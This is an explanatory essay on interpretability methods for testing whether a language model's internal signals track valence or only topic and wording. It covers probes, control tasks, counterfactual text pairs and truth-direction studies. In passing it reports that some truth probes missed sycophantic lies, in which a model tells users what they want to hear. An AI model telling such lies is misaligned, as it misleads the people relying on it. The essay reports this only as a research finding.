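# How to Tell Whether a Language Model Represents a Variable Such as Valence or Only Its Topic

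## What would it mean for a model to represent valence and not just topic?

The sentences "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" share a topic but differ in valence. Topic is what a text is about, here an application to a PhD program, whatever the outcome. Valence is how good or bad a model represents something as being, on a scale from negative to positive. A language model computes different internal numbers for the two sentences, and it tends to answer the first with congratulations and the second with sympathy.

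The pair of sentences comes from *Negative Before Positive*, in which Venkatesh (2026) concluded that three small open models encode valence as "a separable internal variable". Sofroniew and colleagues had earlier reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finding a difference between the numbers for the two sentences isn't enough to support such claims, because the sentences contain different words and some difference is certain. The claims depend on what that difference consists of.

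### How a model processes a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers; the models in Venkatesh's study have between 16 and 36. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's activation separately. The model predicts the next token only from the last token's activation at the last layer, so any information in the sentence that affects the prediction must reach that activation.

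The residual stream is the running activation at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step at layer $\ell$ in a form that simplifies to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{network output}.$$

Because layers add to the stream and do not start it afresh, a later layer can still read what an early layer wrote.

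An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space. Researchers treat the projection $w^\top h$, which measures how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $w$, as the amount of some variable. The simplest way to find a direction, called the difference of means, is to average the activations for each of two sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the modest version, that some concepts do, and substantial evidence against the version that all concepts do.

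Researchers often use three tools to study this question. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "good news", from activations alone. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$, to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Venkatesh stores the activations from the "accepted" sentence, runs the model on the neutral sentence "I just received an email about my PhD program today", and replaces the activations at one layer with the stored ones. If the output then shifts towards congratulation, that layer carries information that contributes to the difference between the two responses. Repeating the swap at every layer shows how the effect varies with depth.

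### Five explanations of a valence signal

If a probe sorts good news from bad with high accuracy, or a direction separates the two, the model may represent valence, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

The signal may track topic. If the good news in a sample is mostly about weddings and the bad news mostly about hospitals, a detector of hospitals will separate the two well. The signal may also track particular words. Venkatesh concedes that a model which merely recognises the word "rejected" could give the same probing result as one with a rich representation of valence. Or it may track a related variable, such as arousal (how intense an emotional state is, pleasant or not) or approval (whether conduct earns praise or blame). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along an anger direction made a model produce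 extreme profanity, which suggested that the direction encoded the intensity of negative feeling. The signal may also track the reply the model is about to give. "Congratulations" and "I'm sorry" are different next words, so the final activation has to distinguish them even if nothing earlier in the model amounts to a judgement that the news is good.

Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens to the signal when somebody edits the text. The table lists these predictions, with arousal as the related variable.

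| Edit to the text | Topic | Particular words | Arousal | Coming reply | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" becomes "rejected", same programme | stays | changes | stays, if both are equally intense | changes | changes |
| The PhD place becomes a job offer, still good news | changes | changes | stays | stays | stays |
| The acceptance comes in unusual words ("They said yes") | stays | changes | stays | stays | stays |
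| Excitement at the acceptance becomes quiet contentment | stays | stays, if "accepted" remains | changes | mostly stays | stays |
| An instruction asks for a translation of the news, not an answer | stays | stays | stays | changes | stays |

No single row isolates valence. The first row, which contrasts the two PhD sentences, is evidence against the topic explanation but doesn't rule out the words or reply explanations. Testing for approval requires a separate edit, such as "I cheated on the entrance exam and got in", which reports a good outcome for the speaker but conduct that most readers would condemn. More than one explanation can also be true. A direction may be two parts valence and one part topic, in which case each edit produces some change and only the size of that change is informative.

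### What "separable" means

A separable variable is one whose internal representation can change while topic and wording stay fixed, and stay fixed while they change. Let $m(x)$ be the internal measurement for a text $x$, for instance its projection on a direction. Valence is separable by that measurement if two conditions hold:

1. when two texts differ in valence and agree in topic and wording, $m$ differs, and in the right order;
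2. when two texts agree in valence and differ in topic or wording, $m$ stays about the same.

A detector of topic fails both conditions, and so does a detector of the word "rejected". Researchers can test the first condition by using context to change the valence of a phrase while keeping its words the same. For example, "The number went up" is good news after a remark about a team's wins and bad news after a remark about its losses, so researchers can compare the model's activations on those four words in the two contexts.

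Separability only makes sense for variables that can vary independently. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a hidden variable that is influenced by the context and in turn influences the output $Y$. Two concepts $W$ and $Z$ are "causally separable" if $Y(W=w, Z=z)$ is well defined for every pair of values, meaning every combination has a possible output. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because they cannot vary freely of each other.

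Valence can vary independently of topic, because a PhD application and a job application can each end well or badly. Grief, however, is negative by definition. So it makes sense to require that a model's representation of valence vary independently of its representation of topic, but not of its representation of grief.

Causal separability is a fact about the concepts. Whether a given model keeps them apart is a further matter, for which Park and colleagues give a condition. Take two contexts with activations $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, such as the openings "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They form a clean contrast for $W$ if the second makes $W=1$ more probable and if, for every causally separable $Z$,

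$$\frac{P(W,Z\mid\lambda_1)}{P(W,Z\mid\lambda_0)}=\frac{P(W\mid\lambda_1)}{P(W\mid\lambda_0)}.$$

Since $P(W,Z\mid\lambda)=P(Z\mid W,\lambda)\,P(W\mid\lambda)$, the equation reduces to $P(Z\mid W,\lambda_1)=P(Z\mid W,\lambda_0)$, so the distribution of $Z$ given $W$ is the same for $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. A vector represents $W$ if the differences between all such pairs point along it. Park and colleagues prove that adding this vector raises the probability of the target concept without affecting separable concepts.

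In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the most probable next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most probable word and moved "king" out of the top five, but did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King". A valence direction that met the same standard would change congratulations to sympathy without changing the topic, for example from a PhD programme to a hospital.

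### Correlated in the world, separate in the model

Funerals are mostly sad and weddings mostly happy, so valence and topic correlate in ordinary text. A model can still represent them separately, because two variables are separable as long as each combination of their values can occur, however rarely. Park and colleagues likewise note that causally separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text. Some weddings end in disaster, and a model that stored one number for both variables would predict the next words of those stories badly.

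A small calculation shows why the correlation still causes trouble for researchers. Suppose a model stores valence $v$ along a direction $a$ and topic $t$ along a perpendicular direction $b$, both of length one, so that

$$h = v\,a + t\,b.$$

Suppose a model represents valence $v$ and topic $t$ along separate directions $a$ and $b$, so that its activation is $va+tb$. Suppose also that good and bad news in a sample tend to cover different topics, so the good news averages $v=1$ and $t=0.6$ and the bad news averages $v=-1$ and $t=-0.6$. The difference of means is then $2a+1.2b$, so the resulting "valence direction" contains a good deal of topic even though the model keeps the two separate. Park and colleagues note that a probe for French could also pick up maleness if French text were disproportionately about men.

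There are three reasons to be cautious about applying this framework to valence. Park and colleagues built it for the final vectors used to compute a model's next word, and they leave intermediate layers, which much of the work on valence studies, to later research. Their experiments also rely on pairs of single words that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that a concept such as truthfulness has no such pairs, and that any one pair can correspond to several concepts. For example, "accepted" and "rejected" differ in approval as well as in valence.

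An angle near 90 degrees between a valence direction and a topic direction is also weak evidence that the model represents the two separately. Training does not determine this angle, because a model's vectors can be transformed in ways that change the angles between them but leave every prediction the same. The result therefore depends on a choice of geometry. Park and colleagues choose one in which separable concepts should be perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of their work, argues that concepts come out perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they should not. A right angle between valence and topic would be stronger evidence if someone showed that unrelated or nonsensical pairs do not produce it too.

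### Decoding, use and specific use

"The model represents valence" can mean that researchers can decode valence from its activations, that the model uses valence, or that the model uses valence specifically. Each claim is stronger than the last, and evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one.

Decoding requires only that a probe succeed, which shows that the activations carry information about the property. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same sense, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, though no system treats them as being about anything. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the weakness to training the probe on the model's activations separately, after the model has been trained and without involving its original task. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations correlate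 with the property, but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

A model uses information only if its output depends on that information. This can be measured separately from whether the information can be decoded. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how models encode the category a term belongs to, and scored each direction on how well it decoded the category and how much it controlled the predicted words. Decoding accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across models and subject areas. The causal score varied far more from model to model. In Qwen3 14B, the category could often be decoded with reasonable accuracy, but moving the activation along its direction barely changed the model's predictions.

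Specific use requires that the effect of an intervention come from valence and not from something correlated with it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that an intervention effect whose confidence interval excludes zero does not establish specificity, because correlated structure can produce the effect. For example, adding the direction $2a+1.2b$ from the calculation above would probably make a model's replies warmer, and the result would replicate, but part of what the experimenter added would be topic. To support a claim of specific use, the experimenter must show that the intervention changes valence-related output, that it does not change other output, and that a control direction (random or unrelated, and matched in size or disruptiveness) does not have the same effect.

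### The philosophical standards

These distinctions follow a longer philosophical discussion of when an internal state represents something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns each into a test. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

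Her information criterion requires that the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on held-out texts is enough to show this, because its error sets an upper bound on the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known.

A model meets the use criterion if it draws on that information to perform its task. To test this, the experimenter reduces the information about one property, leaves the rest of the activation alone, and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives a grammatical example. After "the man with the children", a model might assign 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural brings these to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses the information. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of use, because the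 intervention would have damaged tense and left number intact. If the model uses information about valence, reducing it should leave the model able to discuss the PhD programme sensibly but unable to tell whether to celebrate.

Under Harding's control condition, an intervention on one property should leave the results of probes for every other property nearly unchanged. The condition is needed to show that the model uses information about that property in particular, but nobody can satisfy it in full, since no list of other properties is complete. Harding accepts approximations, and adds that where two properties are so entangled that neither can change without the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the model represents. This could be true of valence and a closely related property such as approval.

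The remaining criterion, misrepresentation, is that the activation can be wrong about its input. A model might register "Great, another rejection" as good news and reply cheerfully. If correcting only the valence in the activation fixes the reply, the original activation misrepresented the sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

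Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for belief, meaning an internal mark of whether a sentence is true. Each standard is a matter of degree and has a counterpart for valence.

- Accuracy: the readings should be mostly right where the answer is settled. A valence reading should be right about plain cases of good and bad news.
- Coherence: readings should survive rephrasing and respect logic. "I was not rejected" should not read as bad news because it contains "rejected".
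- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work across subjects. A direction that works for careers and reverses for health would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in the role proper to it, when it determines its output.

They require several standards because each is easy to meet alone. On a dataset of well-settled facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners", so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of these it has found. In earlier work, they took probes that had scored over 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A coherence test has the same limitation, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

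Accuracy is harder to score for valence than for truth because the same event can be good for one person and bad for another. "My rival got rejected" is bad for the rival and perhaps good for the speaker, so scoring accuracy requires first deciding whose good counts. Coherence and uniformity help test alternative explanations, since a word detector should fail the coherence test and a topic detector should fail the uniformity test. A related variable could still pass both tests, along with accuracy, wherever it agrees with valence on the available texts. Harding's control condition is a better test of that explanation.

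A model could meet these standards without feeling anything. Harding's account covers only representations in components of a system, and does not address what the whole system might experience. A model can represent a rejection as bad for the applicant without feeling bad itself, much as a reader can follow a character's misfortune without sharing it. The same caution applies when the intervention targets the model's own state. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) found that steering models along a valence direction affected their later choices, but they write that it "remains unclear" whether any subjective experience accompanies these traces.

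## What does a probe's accuracy prove?

Researchers usually start looking for valence inside a model by training a probe and measuring its accuracy on texts left out of its training. How much an accuracy of, say, 90% proves depends largely on the choice of texts.

### Weddings and funerals

Suppose a dataset has 100 positive texts and 100 negative ones. Of the positive texts, 80 are about weddings and 20 are about funerals, such as a funeral where two estranged brothers make peace. The negative texts are the reverse, with 20 about weddings and 80 about funerals. Suppose also that a model's activations represent the topic of each text but not its valence. A probe trained on them to predict valence will learn to label weddings positive and funerals negative, and will score 80%. On a new sample with 50 weddings and 50 funerals in each group, the same rule scores 50%, which is chance. On a sample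 with the original proportions reversed, it scores 20%.

Testing the probe on held-out texts doesn't expose the problem if they come from the same source, because texts about weddings are mostly positive there too. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

Looking at one topic at a time helps, but accuracy is a misleading measure for it. In the first sample, 80% of the wedding texts are positive, so a probe that calls every wedding text positive is 80% accurate on them. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe separates the groups perfectly but backwards. The topic detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on the whole sample and 0.5 on the wedding texts.

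### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A high score can also come from the probe's capacity to learn. An activation in a mid-sized model contains about 4,000 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred texts. Testing on held-out examples guards against this, unless the same items appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word to one of 45 categories such as noun or verb. Common words appear in both sets, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag.

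Their control task measures how far memorising can go. Each distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. The language model has no reason to encode these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

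On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

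Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort that a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Picture a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a probe, and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover every label. The description length is the total number of bits,

$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

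where $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and an even guess between two labels costs one bit. If the activations have a clear structure, a simple probe captures it and the total is short.

In ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The scores differ by less than six points, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to send and the random tags took 470. A second method, which sends the tags in growing batches and retrains the probe after each one, gave similar figures of 96 and 515 kilobits. Its code is shorter when the probe can learn a regularity from few examples.

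Voita and Titov's measure penalises complex probes, and tuning a probe for selectivity tends to have the same effect. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice. If the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe, however complex. They then point out that this aim has a trivial answer. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so the activations for all the tokens together determine the sentence $S$. For any property $T$ of the sentence, it follows that

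$$I(T; R) = I(T; S),$$

where $R$ is the full set of activations and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A strong enough probe can therefore recover anything computable from the text. Since readers can tell good news from bad by reading it, the activations contain valence in this sense even if the model does nothing with it. A claim that the model represents valence has to mean more than this, for instance that valence is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that reading, but note that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously.

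Selectivity also has a weakness, because accuracy on a control task depends partly on how easily the representation lets the probe identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared GPT-2 with a version whose learned weights were replaced with random ones. With the random weights, accuracy on the control task's random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural-network probe, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one.

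This complicates comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than probes on its first layer but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would raise the first-layer probes' accuracy on both tasks.

### Why random labels miss a topic confound

None of these measures would reveal that the wedding detector tracks topic rather than valence. If an experimenter shuffles the valence labels among the 200 texts and retrains the probe, topic no longer predicts the label and held-out accuracy falls to 50%. The original probe then has a selectivity of 30 points, all of it due to topic. Description length doesn't reveal the problem either, because "weddings are positive" is a very simple rule that reduces the number of bits needed to send the labels from 200 to about 144.

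Random labels have no systematic relation to the content of the texts, so they only test for memorisation. The wedding detector relies on a real regularity in the sample, and shuffling the labels destroys that regularity along with valence. Valence also usually depends on the whole sentence, but Belinkov notes that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

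A more useful control label is based on the confound, topic. The experimenter labels each wedding "positive" with probability 0.8 and each funeral "positive" with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened at the event. The table gives the expected accuracy for two hypothetical models, one whose activations encode only topic and one whose activations encode only valence.

| Test | Activations carry only topic | Activations carry only valence |
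|---|---|---|
| Original labels, original sample | 80% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |
| Labels that follow topic | 80% | 68% |
| Original labels, balanced topics | 50% | 100% |
| Original labels, topics absent from training | about 50% | 100% |

The valence model scores above chance on the labels that follow topic because valence and topic still correlate in the sample. The useful measure is the drop in accuracy from the original labels, which is zero for the topic model and 32 points for the valence model. A real model probably represents both variables. Its probe could score close to 100% on the original labels and 80% on the labels that follow topic, and topic could not explain the difference of about 20 points. In a sample with many topics, the experimenter can give each topic a random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words.

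### Text-only classifiers and held-out topics

Balanced samples and topic-based labels control only for confounds that the experimenter has thought of. A classifier trained on surface features of the text, with no access to the model, catches more confounds because it picks up any simple cue in topic or wording that predicts the label. Research on pain and pleasure in language models has used such a lexical baseline. Pimentel and colleagues similarly compared the language model BERT with word vectors that ignore context, using part-of-speech tags. BERT gave the higher estimate of information about the tags in only five of eleven languages, so most of what a probe could find was already available from the words.

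Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the text-only score the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For the weddings and funerals, the floor is 80% and the ceiling 100%, so a probe that scores 90% covers half the gap. Garg applied this to published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes had scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier given only short sequences of characters and words from the conversations scored between 92% and 98%.

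The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the text alone was nearly enough to identify them. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. When the floor is high, the test can't detect a representation even if the model has one. An experimenter can lower the floor by writing different texts, such as vignettes without emotional keywords.

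A low floor can also mislead, because a probe could beat it without any help from valence if it recognises the topic more reliably than a word-count classifier does. Such a classifier may not connect "nuptials" with "wedding", while a language model does.

The same confound affects research on benchmark contamination, which tests whether a benchmark was in a model's training data. Researchers often compare older documents, which were probably in the training data, with newer ones that could not have been. The two sets also differ in topic and style. Braun reports in *Excess Separability* (2026) that Das and colleagues separated such sets well with a classifier that did not use the model at all.

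Braun therefore requires two controls: a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences. In six tests on the Pythia models, the baseline accuracy of probes varied between layers, by up to 29.1 points on a sample split by date. It varied more when the two sets of texts differed more on the surface (a correlation of 0.87). Correcting for this variation also introduces error. The p-value of Braun's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once uncertainty in the correction was included.

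A more direct test is to leave whole topics out of training. For example, a probe trained on weddings and funerals can be tested on exam results or medical news, where a rule about weddings doesn't help. Each new topic should include both good and bad outcomes. Otherwise, a probe that detects celebrations instead of valence could still transfer from weddings to graduations. Concept erasure complements this test by removing topic information from the activations.

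Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how much a probe's score can fall on tasks it wasn't trained on. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and used probes to predict which activations would produce the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 when training and test questions came from the same task. It fell to 0.71 on other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning and to 0.65 on tasks that needed a different type, where less than half of the advantage over chance remained. That remaining advantage suggests that the tasks share some structure, but the within-task score alone would have greatly overstated how much.

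### Truth probes as a test of transfer

Researchers have tested transfer between topics most thoroughly on truth. Like valence, truth belongs to whole statements, and a single "not" can reverse it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of true and false statements, each with one topic and one template. One set was about which countries cities are in, another was about what Spanish words mean, and others were about how numbers compare. Topic cannot separate the true statements in a set from the false ones, because they share it. If a probe trained on one set also works on another, it cannot depend on features specific to the first.

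They also included negated statements, on which Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed. Negation is a demanding test because it separates truth from variables that usually accompany it. In plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore fail on the negated statements, even though it would pass on the plain ones.

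A text-only baseline can explain some of these results but not others. Garg's text-only classifier reached 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those sets shows little. But when the classifier was trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, it fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, the classifier scored 50% on negated translations and the probes scored 96% to 99%. Neither topic nor a simple preference for probable text explains that last result.

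Other researchers tried to find truth without labels. Burns and colleagues introduced a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It completes each question with both "Yes" and "No", assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and looks for a direction that minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

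The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth satisfy this criterion. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a wedding. Setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero, so a probe can satisfy the criterion perfectly by detecting weddings instead of truth.

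The proof doesn't show that the method will find such a feature in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it on film reviews. The variable they intended to find was whether a review was positive or negative, which is close to valence. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods scored 50% on sentiment. Two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word, and contrast-consistent search did so with 100% accuracy on many random starts.

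A more natural distractor had the same effect. When the prompt gave the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still contained the sentiment, but as a less prominent grouping. An unsupervised search for valence could similarly find topic instead, since topic is often among the most prominent differences between texts. Labels solve this problem only if they are not correlated with topic.

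In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for the failures on negation. In their account, truth occupies two directions. Along $t_G$, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not the sentence is negated. Along $t_P$, the difference reverses in negated sentences. With $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and $\tau = -1$ for a false one, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

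$$\tau(t_G + t_P) \text{ in affirmative sentences and } \tau(t_G - t_P) \text{ in negated ones.}$$

A difference of means computed from affirmative sentences alone points along $t_G + t_P$. Its reading on a negated sentence is then

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

If the two vectors have equal length, the reading is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets a researcher separate the two components. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Bürger and colleagues' procedure, which fits one direction for truth and another for polarity (affirmative or negated) and classifies statements by their positions along both. A valence probe trained only on sentences like "I was rejected" could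 fail on "I was not rejected" for the same reason.

Later work found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 these probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes transferred to negated statements.

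A failure on negation may therefore reflect the choice of layer, and it may also reflect the choice of model. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and hypothesised that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe.

Probes transfer unevenly between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues found that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in quite different directions, and probes with more similar directions transferred better. Poulis and colleagues found that placing "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced truth directions almost perpendicular to those found without it.

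In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Each of those datasets had its own decodable signal, so the direction the probes had learned did not transfer. Training on more than one dataset raised transfer by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models. Ying and colleagues found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

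These findings make a probe's failure to transfer hard to interpret. Training on one topic doesn't favor a direction that works on every topic over one that works only on that topic, so the probe's failure elsewhere doesn't show that the model lacks a general variable. Success after training on every topic is also limited evidence for a general variable, because a probe with thousands of inputs can combine a separate cue for each topic. A valence probe would provide better evidence if it were trained on several topics, with negated sentences among them, and then succeeded on topics left out of training.

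### Properties that a model encodes but does not need

Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the activations carry valence. A network can carry a property that its task doesn't require, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Always guessing the more common label would score 50%.

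Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When training began from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%, but it was again the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In another experiment, the networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

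These networks are much smaller than current language models and had narrower training. Valence is more useful to a model trained to predict text of every kind, since valence affects what people write next. Such a model might still represent a message's valence without using it to produce a given reply. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if suppressing a property does not reduce a model's performance, the model does not need that property. A drop in performance would not prove that the model needs the property.

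## How can texts be written so that only valence changes?

An experimenter can keep topic from predicting valence by writing the texts in counterfactual pairs. The two texts in each pair are meant to differ in only one property, as the two sentences about the PhD programme differ in valence. Each topic then appears once with each valence.

### Editing one property at a time

The practice comes from work on text classifiers. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews. The workers had to make each review fit its new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

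The revised reviews showed how much classifiers had relied on incidental words. A linear classifier based on word counts scored 80% on the original reviews but 51% on the revised ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had left such words unchanged because a film's genre doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked it.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended that the experts who build a dataset also write its contrast sets. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test item, most of which change the correct answer, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues warn that failing shows a model has learned the wrong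 rule, but passing doesn't show it has learned the right one, because nobody can write every nearby variation. Likewise, passing a test on counterfactual pairs doesn't show that a probe has learned valence.

Edits can also target the valence of one part of a text. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked workers to change what restaurant reviews conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise and to leave the rest alone. This expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, and five people checked each edit. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and a worker edits it to say the lobster was terrible. Because one review can be positive about the food and negative about the service, researchers can use these texts to check which part's valence an internal measurement follows.

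### Why swapping one word is not enough

The simplest pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) had a language model list 100 subjects for each concept, put each subject into a template to make pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and used the difference of means as a direction.

Suppose that a sentence's activation is the sum of a contribution $t$ from its topic, a contribution $w$ from the particular word, and valence along a direction $a$, with a value of $1$ for good and $-1$ for bad. The difference within a pair is

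$$(t + w_{\text{happy}} + a) - (t + w_{\text{sad}} - a) = (w_{\text{happy}} - w_{\text{sad}}) + 2a.$$

The topic cancels, but the difference between the two words remains. Adding more sentences about chefs and teachers doesn't help, because every pair contains the same two words. Even if the model had no representation of valence, so that $a$ was zero, the method would still return a direction that separated the sentences perfectly.

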